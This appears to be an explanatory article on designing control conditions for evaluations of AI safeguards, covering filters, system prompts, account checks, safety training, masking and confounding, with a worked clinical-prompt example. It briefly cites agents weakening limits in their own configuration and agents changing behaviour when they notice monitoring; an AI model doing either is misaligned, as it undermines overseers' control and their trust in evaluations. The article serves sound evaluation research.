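# Confounded control conditions in evaluations of AI safeguards

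## Where the safeguards of an AI service sit

Companies that offer AI models, and businesses that build products on those models, use safeguards to make harmful answers and actions less likely. Evaluators often test a safeguard by removing it. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 risky requests to an assistant whose written instructions include a safety rule, and the assistant refuses 97 of them. The evaluator then deletes the rule and sends the same requests again, and the assistant refuses 96. The rule may do nothing, but every other safeguard was still running after the deletion and could have hidden the rule's effect. The company hosting the model may run a filter that stopped most of the refused requests both times, and the model may have learned in training to refuse the others. The evaluator can't tell from the two totals which safeguard stopped which requests.

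Some of the confusion comes from people saying "the model" when they mean a larger system. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) separate the two in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The model is the trained neural network with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The system is that model plus a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which people use it, and one model can underpin many systems. An outsider who sends requests to a hosted model is testing a system. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a study of biology assistants, therefore evaluates the whole access path, which is everything a request passes through between the user and the delivered answer.

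### One request, from the user to the answer

Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products runs a chat assistant on a model hosted by an outside provider. The assistant can look up stock and place orders. Its instructions include "Never explain how to make toxic gas from household products." An evaluator, posing as a customer, asks which two cleaners give off the most gas when mixed.

The message reaches the shop's own software first, and the shop may check it there before calling the model. In the documentation for its campus AI service, UC San Diego tells developers to run such a check before the main model request, log the decision, and choose in advance what the application does if the check returns an invalid result or none. An application that blocks whenever its checker breaks down will stop requests that nobody has judged risky. The shop owns this check and can turn it off, but an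 evaluator posing as a customer cannot, and may not know that it exists.

Next the shop's software puts the system prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave, in front of the customer's message. It sends both to the provider through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The shop wrote the system prompt and can delete any sentence of it. In a provider's own chat apps, the provider writes the system prompt. Anthropic does this for the Claude apps and, according to its *System Prompts* (2026), updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. So an evaluator who tests Claude in the app and one who tests it through the API are working with different instructions, even if neither has written any.

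Anthropic publishes these prompts, which outsiders can't usually count on, but the published text is incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked the model about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. Its answer gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the app adds depending on which features are in use. A model's account of its own prompt is generally weak evidence, but this one fits the fact that the rules had to come from somewhere.

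The provider runs account checks, which concern the sender as much as the text. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, access and model behaviour depend on the approved organisation and project, so two evaluators can send the same words to the same model name and get different treatment. An account's earlier requests can also affect how later ones are treated. OpenAI sorts requests to some models by risk, returns an error and sends a warning email when an organisation repeatedly reaches a high threshold, and ends access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. An evaluator who runs 500 risky requests with the safety rule and then 500 without it may run the second batch on an account the provider has already begun to restrict.

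Only the provider can lift these checks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a developer might do so for a test. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate group of testers then works out how hard it is to get around a ban.

The provider's input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "violence" or "harmless". If the filter blocks the question about gas, the model never receives it, and the shop cannot reverse that afterwards. The provider owns the filter and sets the terms for switching it off. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers of its Azure cloud service turn filtering partly or fully off only after approving their use case.

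The provider may add text of its own between the filter and the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to expect reminders or warnings from Anthropic when a classifier fires or some other condition holds. Anthropic appends the reminder for long conversations to the user's own message. That prompt is for the chat apps, and it does not show whether similar reminders are added to requests sent through the API. An evaluator's log would not show them if they were, because it holds only what the evaluator's software sent. The only outward sign may be the count of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Token counting* carried a note that counts may include tokens the company adds automatically for "system optimizations". An unexpectedly high count is therefore at most a hint that some text was added, and it is not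 evidence that the text concerned safety.

Then the model processes all this text. Its training has usually given it a disposition to refuse some requests, which is also a safeguard, although no separate program carries it out. Its trace is an ordinary sentence such as "I can't help with that." The shop can influence this disposition through the system prompt, but only within limits. OpenAI, for example, sets some hard rules for its models that neither users nor developers such as the shop can override. To remove the disposition, an evaluator needs the company that trained the model to supply a helpful-only model, a version without the usual training to refuse.

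The provider's output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, this classifier reviews the request and the answer together, so it can catch an answer that looks innocent alone. It can cut an answer off halfway or hold it back. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns users that an extra check may slow a response, and that the content may then not appear. A long wait may therefore be a sign of a safeguard, though a busy server can cause a similar delay.

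Output that passes the provider's checks goes back to the shop, which can check it again. If the output includes a proposed tool call, which is a request for the application to do something such as place an order, the shop can deny the call or ask a person to approve it. OpenAI recommends this kind of review for sensitive cybersecurity work, together with limits on files and network access, and treats it as separate from the provider's own safeguards. If the shop carries out the call, it sends the result to the model in a new request, which goes through the provider's checks again. A single customer question can take several of these rounds to answer.

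By the time of delivery, a failed request may have stopped at any of these places, and the traces differ. For the Claude API, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three:

- When a streaming classifier steps in, the response ends with a marker that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping.
- When the input fails validation, an error code comes back.
- When the model itself refuses, the response is normal text.

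The classifier's refusals arrive as technically successful responses, so a script that looks only for errors will miss them. Discarding every request with an error is also a mistake, because a safeguard stopped some of those requests. Some software, such as the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, has separate stop reasons for a content filter, a guardrail policy and a classifier refusal.

### The vocabulary of a comparison

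An evaluation that compares results with and without a safeguard has two arms. The treatment arm includes the safeguard under test, so the shop's assistant receives 100 requests with the toxic-gas sentence in its prompt. The control arm omits the safeguard, so the assistant receives the same 100 requests after the evaluator has deleted that sentence from the prompt. Removing one component to see what changes is called an ablation, and deleting only that sentence is a small one.

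A control condition can still include safeguards, even when researchers' labels suggest otherwise. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which presents a method for refining a model's instructions during a conversation, describes its baseline as a response "without any safeguard". The baseline omits the paper's method and sends the user's prompt to the plain model. Such a model normally keeps whatever safety training it has had, and if a provider hosts it, the provider's filters may be running too.

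An intervention here is any visible action a safeguard takes on a request or an answer, rather than a treatment given by researchers, as in medicine. For example, the shop's software intervenes when it deletes the quantities from a recipe and delivers the rest. Mahato ranks four possible outcomes from mildest to strictest (allow, warn, redact and refuse) and counts the last three as interventions. In a refusal, the service declines to help, for example by replying that it won't discuss toxic gases. Anthropic uses "refusal" for both a filter's stop and the model's own reply, so it is useful for evaluators to record which one occurred.

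Over-refusal is an intervention on a harmless request, as when a parent asks which bottles to keep apart in a cupboard and the assistant declines to answer. Test sets for this problem include XSTest and OR-Bench. An evaluation needs harmless requests as well as risky ones, because an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score on the risky ones.

### Safeguards in the evaluator's own software

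Evaluators add safeguards of their own, often for good reasons, and can forget to account for them. The risk is greatest with agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, inside a second boundary. Evaluators can then relax selected safeguards in the sandbox to observe behaviour that those safeguards would otherwise suppress, while the outer boundary still protects the real world.

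That is sensible, but it means that both arms include the outer controls. Suppose an evaluator deletes an instruction not to contact outside websites and counts successful connections. If the test environment blocks the public internet, the count is zero with or without the instruction. Counting attempted connections would avoid this problem, provided the software records them.

Some of these controls disturb a measurement more than others. In Lu's design, a supervisor is a person or an AI system that assesses a proposed action before it goes ahead, and so can change the outcome. A silent monitor records what the agent does without revealing its findings to the agent. Lu keeps the monitor silent because a capable agent may notice that it is being observed and change its behaviour.

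Chat studies can contain the same kind of hidden layer. In the experiment behind *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people compared pairs of replies from AI assistants. To protect them, the researchers ran each reply through a moderation classifier before showing it, and the software replaced any flagged reply with a new one until one passed. This was a reasonable precaution in an experiment that did not test safeguards. In a test of a safety instruction, however, the same software would remove flagged replies from both arms before anybody could rate them. Anthropic also offers an option to retry refused requests automatically on a second model, which would cause a different problem because some answers would come from a model that the evaluator did not mean to test.

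### What an outsider can see and switch off

How much control an evaluator has over a service's safeguards depends mostly on an agreement with the provider. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. An evaluator with no special access tests the commercial product, where the provider's guardrails can hide the model's capabilities. Black-box access means sending requests and reading outputs, and it can include a helpful-only model or permission to disable the classifiers. Grey-box access is deeper and lets the evaluator see how the classifiers responded to each request, while white-box access lets the evaluator inspect the classifiers directly. An evaluator with black-box access might therefore be able to disable a classifier but not see which requests trigger it.

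Information can make up for some missing access. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and a list of the safeguards in place in their minimal level of disclosure, and add the thresholds at which filters act at the next level. An evaluator who has the system prompt may be able to tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because an instruction stopped it.

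| Layer and its place | Owner | Visible trace | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the message, before the model call | Application builder | Entry in the application's log | Application builder |
| System prompt, ahead of the user's message | Application builder, or the provider in its own apps | The text, for those who can read it | Whoever writes it |
| Account checks, on arrival at the provider | Provider | Error, warning email, blocked user or organisation | Provider |
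| Input filter, before the model | Provider | Error code or refusal marker | Provider, sometimes an approved customer |
| Added text, next to the user's message | Provider | Usually none; perhaps a higher token count | Provider |
| Safety training, in the model's weights | Model developer | Refusal in ordinary prose | Developer, by supplying a helpful-only model |
| Output filter, during or after writing | Provider | Answer cut short, refusal marker or delay | Provider, sometimes an approved customer |
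| Checks on tool calls and answers, before delivery | Application builder | Denied call, edited answer or log entry | Application builder |
| Sandbox, supervisor or moderation step, around the whole test | Evaluator | Evaluator's own logs, if they record it | Evaluator, where safety allows |

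## What a comparison with and without a safeguard measures

An evaluator who deletes the toxic-gas sentence from the shop's prompt and compares refusal rates is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The two arms differ only in the instruction.
2. Their refusal rates differ by some amount, d.
3. So d is the instruction's effect.
4. So the instruction would have the effect d in other services too.

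Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, apart from chance variation between runs. Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because the evaluator measured the instruction's effect with only one filter and one model. A service with a different filter could give a different d. Step 1 can also be false, even if the evaluator changed only one sentence, because the provider runs some of the other layers and they may behave differently in the two arms.

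Drug trials raise the same issue. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a control group lets researchers separate the outcomes a treatment causes from those caused by other things, including other treatments. The groups should be alike in everything that could influence the outcome, apart from the treatment under study. But the control group may still receive treatment. In an add-on study, both groups take the standard therapy and one also takes the new drug. Similarly, a control arm in which the provider's filter is still running can be a sound control.

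### An example with 100 requests

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a service, first without a safety instruction and then with it. The provider's filter stops 60 of them each time. The model refuses 30 of the remaining 40 without the instruction and 36 with it. The last column of the table gives a variation in which the instruction also affects the filter. All the numbers are invented.

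| | Without the instruction | With the instruction | With the instruction, and the filter reacts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the filter | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Reach the model | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Refused by the model | 30 | 36 | 27 |
| Refusal rate among requests that reach the model | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Stopped in total | 90 | 96 | 97 |

In the first two columns, the instruction raises the share of requests stopped across the whole service from 90% to 96%, an effect of 6 percentage points. Among requests that reach the model, it raises the refusal rate from 75% to 90%, an effect of 15 percentage points. Both effects come from the same six extra refusals, divided by all 100 requests in the first case and by the 40 that reach the model in the second.

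Neither figure is the effect the instruction would have with no filter, because the model never received the other 60 requests and the test can't show how it would have answered them. If they are the most blatant ones and the model would refuse them with or without the instruction, the effect without a filter is still 6 points. If the model would answer all 60 without the instruction and refuse all 60 with it, the effect is 66 points. The effect could even be negative, because added prompt text sometimes makes results worse. In *PROMPT* (2026), a study of clinical AI prompts, a plain prompt gave 74.8% accuracy at reading symbols, while a structured prompt that lacked the key rule gave 50.1%. If the instruction led the model to answer all 60 requests that it would otherwise have refused, the effect would be minus 54 points.

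So the results fit any overall difference from minus 54 to plus 66 points. The 15-point difference among the 40 requests applies to all 100 only if the other 60 resemble them, and the filter separated the two groups because it classified them differently.

In the last column, the instruction's wording makes the filter more likely to fire, perhaps because the filter processes the user's message together with the system prompt, which now contains the words "toxic gas". The filter stops 70 requests and the model refuses 90% of the remaining 30, for a total of 97. If the instruction had not affected the filter, the total would have been 96, so one of the 7 points comes from the instruction's effect on the filter rather than on the model.

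The model's own refusals fall from 30 to 27 in this version because it has fewer requests left to refuse. An evaluator who counted only those refusals would wrongly conclude that the instruction had made the model more permissive.

Even the comparison of 75% with 90% is doubtful here, because the 30 requests that now reach the model are not the same set as the earlier 40. In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) warn reviewers of medical trials that analysing only the participants who stuck to their assigned treatment can produce serious bias, because the factors that affect recovery may also affect who sticks to the treatment. Likewise, whatever gets a request past the filter may also affect whether the model refuses it.

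### Masking, limited transfer and confounding

People use "confounding" for several problems with a control arm. Separating them matters because a remedy for one may not help with another.

Masking occurs when a safeguard present in both arms stops requests on which the tested safeguard could have shown an effect. In the example, the filter stops 60 requests, masking any effect the instruction might have had on them. If the filter stopped 99, even a perfect instruction could add only one point.

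A model's safety training can mask an effect in the same way. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which in their main experiments were classifiers placed in front of a model. Without a guardrail, only 3 of 100 plainly written harmful requests to an open Qwen model got a harmful answer. One guardrail blocked all 100 requests, but installing it prevented only those three harmful answers. An evaluator can still count blocks to learn which layer acted. Mahato, who divides interventions between the provider and the application's own controls, describes this division as accounting rather than a causal estimate.

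A masked comparison lacks what medical researchers call assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. According to the FDA guidance, finding a difference shows that a trial could detect one, but a trial that finds no difference usually contains no such direct evidence. The same problem applies to the evaluator whose two runs gave 97 and 96 refusals. That result is weak evidence against the instruction until the evaluator shows that the test could have detected an effect.

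With agents, evaluators can sometimes avoid masking by counting attempts, as in the earlier case of blocked website connections. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports both attempted violations and violations that took effect. In one condition, the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but only 41% took effect because controls in the environment stopped the rest.

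Limited transfer is a different problem. The experiment is sound, but the effect it measures holds only alongside the other safeguards that were running. Zhang and colleagues rendered harmful requests as pictures of text and tested a guardrail that can process images. The guardrail cut the attack success rate from 6% to 0% on the Qwen model and from 60% to 2% on Pixtral-12B, another open model. The reduction was 6 points on Qwen and 58 on Pixtral, mainly because Qwen refuses most of these requests without the guardrail, while Pixtral answers most of them. A company that runs Pixtral and reads only the Qwen result would badly underestimate how much the guardrail could help.

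Confounding proper means that some other layer behaves differently in the two arms and affects the outcome, so step 1 is false. A filter that processes the instruction's text can cause this. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns developers that a user's attempt to override a system prompt can look much like the system prompt itself. Amazon's guardrails check input prompts and completions, and AWS advises developers who want to leave out the system instructions to tag the part that the guardrail should check. With one method of calling the model, the filter for prompt attacks does not run if the tags are missing. An evaluator using that method who removes the instruction from one arm's prompt and accidentally drops the tags also removes the filter from that arm.

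The influence can also be indirect. Microsoft notes that an application's design may affect the model's completions and therefore how the filter behaves. For example, if an instruction makes the model answer more cautiously, the output filter has less to catch. These are documented possibilities, but neither company's documentation gives their frequency.

The two arms can also differ because of when they were run, since a provider may update a hosted model or filter between the run with the instruction and the run without it. Zhang and colleagues measured drift of 0 to 10 points between data collections. They also measured how much a defence's score improves when the evaluator lets it read the plain request behind a disguised attack. The improvement was 33 to 60 points in four cases where the arms came from different days, and 23 to 49 points when both arms were collected in one campaign.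 Drift is too small to explain improvements of that size, but it might explain the 6 points in the invented example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study among the threats to a causal conclusion and recommends pinning the model, or fixing its version for the whole study.

Sometimes an experiment requires a second change besides the safeguard. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) compares ways of stopping an agent from weakening the limits in its own configuration. All arms use the same tool descriptions, which is good practice. But six written prohibitions exceed the software's default budget for rules, so the experiment relaxes the budget check in the arms with prohibitions in the prompt. Those arms therefore differ from the unprotected arm in both the prohibitions and the relaxed check. The relaxed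 check probably matters little, but readers can judge that only because the paper discloses it.

Medical reviewers would call most of these cases co-interventions, which are treatments participants receive besides the one under study. They usually check whether the groups receive them equally. Metapsy's *Deviations from intended interventions*, guidance for reviewing psychotherapy trials, describes a therapy group in which many more people take antidepressants than in the control group, and suggests an imbalance of 20% as a rough sign of a problem. In the 100-request example, the filter is balanced when it stops 60 requests in both arms and unbalanced when it stops 60 in one and 70 in the other. Restoring the balance removes the confounding but not the masking. If everyone in both groups took a highly effective antidepressant, the trial might still find little benefit from therapy.

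Higgins and colleagues define confounding strictly, as the result of common causes of group assignment and outcome. A model update fits this definition if the evaluator ran one arm before it and the other after it, since the date then determines both the arm and the model's behaviour. A filter that reacts to the instruction's wording does not fit, because the instruction causes the reaction. Whether that reaction is an error depends on what the evaluator was trying to measure. All 7 points count for a shop owner who wants to know what happens when the sentence goes into the prompt, and they mislead only someone who takes them for the model's response.

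### Choosing the effect to measure

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. Researchers in causal inference often define estimands through potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would have under each possible condition. They observe only one of these results for each unit and have to estimate the others.

For a safeguard test, let Y(s, f) be 1 if the service stops a request and 0 if it doesn't. Here s is 1 when the instruction is present and f is 1 when the filter is on. Let E stand for the average over all 100 requests. Then the example contains two effects that are easy to confuse:

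- The instruction's effect beside the filter is E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,1)], which is 0.96 − 0.90, or 6 points.
- The instruction's effect without the filter is E[Y(1,0)] − E[Y(0,0)], which is unknown because the evaluator ran neither condition.

Reporting the 6 points as the effect of the instruction by itself confuses the second estimand with the first. If the two effects differ, the instruction and the filter interact, as *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* defines the term. The article distinguishes interaction from effect modification, in which researchers change only one factor and compare its effect across groups that already differ in another. The guardrail results on Qwen and Pixtral are an example of effect modification. Nobody removed Qwen's safety training, and the two models differ in many other ways, so the results do not establish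 what the guardrail would do on Qwen without that training. To find an interaction, an evaluator has to be able to switch both safeguards on and off.

Potential outcomes are useful only if each condition has a definite meaning. The consistency assumption is that the result a researcher observes under a treatment equals the potential outcome under that treatment. When the treatment comes in several forms with different results, the assumption fails and researchers compare what *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls "different treatments under the same label".

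VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. If three surgeons get different results, "the effect of surgery" has no single value until somebody specifies the surgeon or averages over all three. Assigning requests to arms at random doesn't remove the problem, because it also arises in randomised trials. "No safeguard" is ambiguous in the same way. One study may use it for a hosted model with a filter, and another for a helpful-only model with no filter. Both would report an effect "compared with no safeguard", but the two effects could differ widely even if the safeguard were identical.

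The treatment can have versions too. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses treatments that people can carry out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity", and the difficulty of applying their estimated effects in other settings. A safety instruction can be similarly compound. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a block of safety text cut the rate of unsafe, overconfident clinical answers from 46.7% to 22.9%. A neutral version with the same section headings cut it to 37.7%, so about 9 of the 24 percentage points of reduction occurred without the safety instruction.

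One solution is to treat every version as a separate treatment. But VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the average over versions is sometimes more relevant. A patient who can't choose the surgeon should want to know the average outcome across surgeons. Similarly, a shop that can't choose which version of a filter its provider runs next month has reason to want the average over versions.

The framework also assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. A provider's account checks can violate this assumption, because the result for the 500th request may depend on the 499 before it.

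### Testing in the real service or in isolation

A business that deploys an assistant has good reason to leave the provider's filter on in both conditions. Its customers will never use the model without the filter, and the business may be unable to switch it off. Keeping everything else running in the control measures what the instruction adds to the service the business actually runs, which in the example is 6 points. A test without the filter might give 40 points and lead the business to accept an instruction that annoys customers with needless refusals and stops only a few more harmful requests.

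Some evidence supports testing in context. The safety scores that companies publish usually come from direct API calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work on a task, and found that scores change substantially across evaluation formats. Two of the three scaffolds had limited effects in the pooled results, however, and the tests covered properties such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which weakens the case. For agents, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Intervene* that the value of an added check depends on the current situation and on what the agent does afterwards. They therefore estimate that value from runs in which checks occur at random while the agent works. Testing the check by itself would leave out the agent's later behaviour.

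The objection is correct, but only about how much the instruction adds in that service. If the business moves to a provider with a weaker filter, or attackers disguise requests so that the filter passes them, the instruction has to handle requests on which nobody has tested it. A business that keeps the instruction as a backup wants to know how it performs when the filter fails, and the 6 points don't measure that. A researcher who claims that one instruction is better than another has a similar problem, because a strong filter can make a good instruction and a useless one look alike.

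Testing in isolation also has drawbacks. As Lu notes, relaxing safeguards for a test creates additional risks, and AI systems under evaluation can harm organisations that have no part in the test. The isolated effect is the instruction's effect in a service with no filter. That is only one possible configuration, so the result isn't the instruction's "true" effect, and the business with a filter couldn't simply add it to the filter's 60 blocks. The two kinds of test measure different things, and an evaluator who can run only one should choose based on the decision that depends on the result.

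Whichever test the evaluator runs, they have to describe the control accurately. The control in the example stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, so calling it a no-safeguard baseline would be false. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims from trials with human participants that adapts easily to safeguard tests. An adequate claim states the task, the treatment, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period, and adds that conclusions beyond that scope need more evidence. In the example, the evaluator could write: "On these 100 harmful requests, adding the instruction raised the share stopped from 90% to 96%, compared with the same service without the instruction. The provider's filter and the model's safety training were active in both arms, and both ran in the same week. We did not test the instruction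 without the filter." A real report would also give a confidence interval.

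## What changes when an instruction is deleted from a prompt

Suppose the evaluator of the shop's assistant has taken care of the provider's side. The filter acts alike in both arms, both arms use the same model version, and the prompts differ by one sentence: "Never explain how to make toxic gas from household products." Deleting that sentence still changes several things at once:

- The prohibition goes, which is the change the evaluator has in mind.
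- The prompt becomes ten words shorter and the lines below move up.
- The model loses a hint about the situation. A shop that writes such a rule probably has customers who ask about toxic gas, and a model that picks up the hint may be warier of any question about mixing cleaners.
- Other lines may take over. If the prompt also contains "Refuse requests that could get someone hurt", much of the prohibition survives the deletion.

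The difference in refusal rates combines the effects of all these changes. That is enough for a shop owner deciding whether to include this exact sentence, but a researcher can't conclude from it that prohibitions work, and a developer who wants to shorten the prompt can't tell which words matter.

### What an instruction implies

Political scientists have had the same problem with human respondents. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses studies of whether voters are less willing to attack a democracy. Researchers describe a country that is building nuclear weapons, tell some respondents that it is a democracy and others that it isn't, and compare the two groups' support for an attack. But people who read "democracy" also tend to imagine a richer, mostly Christian country that trades with the United States. Any of those beliefs could make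 them less willing to attack.

Two versions of a text have information equivalence if every reader would have the same background beliefs after reading either one. Suppose only one version describes a country as a democracy. If that description also changes readers' background beliefs, the difference between the two versions' readers need not match the effect of believing that the country is a democracy. Assigning readers to versions at random doesn't prevent this, because the text itself causes the change.

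Dafoe and colleagues checked information equivalence with placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. They surveyed 3,080 Americans and asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its wealth, religion and alliances. With the basic text, the two groups gave different answers on all ten background features. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract hardly helped. Adding details about trade and alliances mostly balanced beliefs about those subjects and left the others unbalanced. A story in which chance decided the type of government did best. In it, an assassin's bullet either killed the president, which led to a military coup, or hit the president in the shoulder. All the versions still supported the same broad conclusion about democracies, so a failure of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a result.

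Language models fill in background details too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a grocery store customer. They varied the price of 40 products and asked the model what the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher past price, although today's price can't affect what someone paid before. It also treated competing products as more expensive. Its simulated demand rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas demand among roughly 1,000 real respondents only fell.

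Specifying the missing details made them too important to the decision. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product in a Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competing product. Telling the models that the researchers had drawn the price at random worked better, reducing prediction error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model.

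Both papers concern descriptions of a scenario, so they don't establish that a safety rule has similar side effects. They do make it plausible, and an evaluator can check. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, propose a version of the placebo test for simulated users. They ask about traits that the experiment should leave alone, such as a user's race, and compare the answers between conditions. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answers:

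TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | treatment) − P(z | control)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. In the shop's case, the evaluator could make a separate copy of each conversation and ask the model there who the customer probably is. Suppose that with the toxic-gas rule the model answers "a worried parent" 40% of the time, "a cleaner" 30% and "someone planning harm" 30%. Without the rule, the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The distance is half of 10 + 10 + 20, or 20 percentage points. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so the evaluator should also compare two batches that used the same prompt.

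The rule may work partly by making the model more likely to infer that a customer is planning harm. The shop owner would still want to know this, because the model may then also turn away a parent who asks which bottles to keep apart.

### A clinical instruction in four versions

The study of overconfident clinical answers mentioned earlier, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, is the most useful example here because its author, the physician Koyar Afrasyab, compared the instruction with more than just a prompt without it. Afrasyab took medical questions from three public collections, removed details from many of them, and gave them to four models: Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 300 items under two prompts, for a total of 1,200 pairs of answers.

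The standard prompt asked for an answer "as accurately and safely as possible", so the control arm also had a brief safety instruction. The other prompt, the wrapper, told the model to list what evidence was present and what was missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged the answers for unsafe overconfidence. Roughly, an answer is unsafely overconfident if it commits to a diagnosis, treatment or plan on insufficient or contradictory information without admitting uncertainty or asking for what is missing.

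By that judge's count, unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 21.8 to 27.7 percentage points. Only the standard prompt's answer was unsafe in 348 pairs, and only the wrapper's was in 52. Some of those 52 may be noise. When Afrasyab ran two cheaper models five times on the same prompts, all five labels agreed in only 68% of cases, although the average effect was stable.

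Afrasyab wrote two more prompts to find out which part of the wrapper mattered, and ran each on 120 of the items with all four models, for 480 answers per prompt. Both prompts kept the wrapper's four section labels, such as EVIDENCE MISSING, but changed the advice that went with them.

| Prompt | Section labels | Advice to the model | Unsafe overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
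| Neutral scaffold | Yes | State whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Wrapper | Yes | Don't commit if the information is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Forced commitment | Yes | Commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

The neutral scaffold alone produced a drop of 9.0 points (confidence interval 6.2 to 11.8), and adding the advice to abstain produced a further drop of 14.8 points (11.6 to 17.8). An evaluator who had run only the standard prompt and the full wrapper could have credited the advice with the whole 23.8-point drop.

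The forced-commitment prompt addresses a different concern, that the judge was rewarding the labels themselves. Answers with the same labels had unsafe rates ranging from 22.9% to 79.8%, so the labels can't explain the scores. Longer answers don't explain the neutral scaffold's better results either, since its median answer was 128 words, compared with 143 under the standard prompt.

The split into 9.0 and 14.8 points is imprecise, though, because the neutral scaffold adds more than format. Its EVIDENCE MISSING heading can lead the model to look for gaps, and the prompt includes a direct question about whether the information is sufficient. Some of the 9.0 points may therefore come from a mild safety instruction.

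Afrasyab also notes that the two parts add up to the full effect. They always will, because the middle rate cancels out when (46.7 − 37.7) is added to (37.7 − 22.9), leaving 46.7 − 22.9. The sum therefore can't show that the labels and the advice work independently. Testing this would require another prompt with the advice to abstain but no labels.

One of the study's robustness checks comes close to this. Afrasyab tested two paraphrases of the wrapper, one in plain prose without labels and one with different labels, on 80 items with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The paraphrases reduced unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 points for the original wrapper on the same items. If the labels added 9 points wherever they appeared, the version without them should have produced a smaller reduction. This doesn't entirely rule out an effect from the labels, since the prose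 version may still lead the model through the same steps.

 The likeliest explanation is that the labels help a prompt that lacks the advice and add little to one that has it.

### How the judge changes the size of the effect

Afrasyab had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, score the same 1,200 pairs. The wrapper also helped by Sonnet's scores, but the reduction was 13.1 points instead of the 24.7 measured with GPT-5.4-nano. The two judges gave the same verdict on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both scored. In nearly all the disagreements, only GPT-5.4-nano labeled the answer unsafe (1,147 answers, compared with 15 that only Sonnet labeled unsafe).

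Three physicians then reviewed answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' labels. In a set of 120 answers, a majority of the physicians called 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. In a set of 90 with many disputed answers, Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings as unreliable, partly because 79 of the 90 explanations were nearly identical. The other two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. The last set, of 72 answers, included more cases likely to produce unsafe answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that the majority called unsafe, along with almost half of the safe ones.

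GPT-5.4-nano therefore seems to miss few unsafe answers and to flag far too many safe ones, although six unsafe answers are too few to be sure. If physicians object to only about 7% of answers, the 24.7-point drop in flagged answers can hardly reflect an equal drop in answers that a physician would call unsafe.

This also matters for the split between labels and advice, because only GPT-5.4-nano scored the two extra prompts. The gap between the two judges was 54 points for Gemini's answers and under 5 for Grok's. A judge whose harshness varies that much between models might also vary between prompts. That could put the prompts in the wrong order, whereas equal harshness on every prompt would not.

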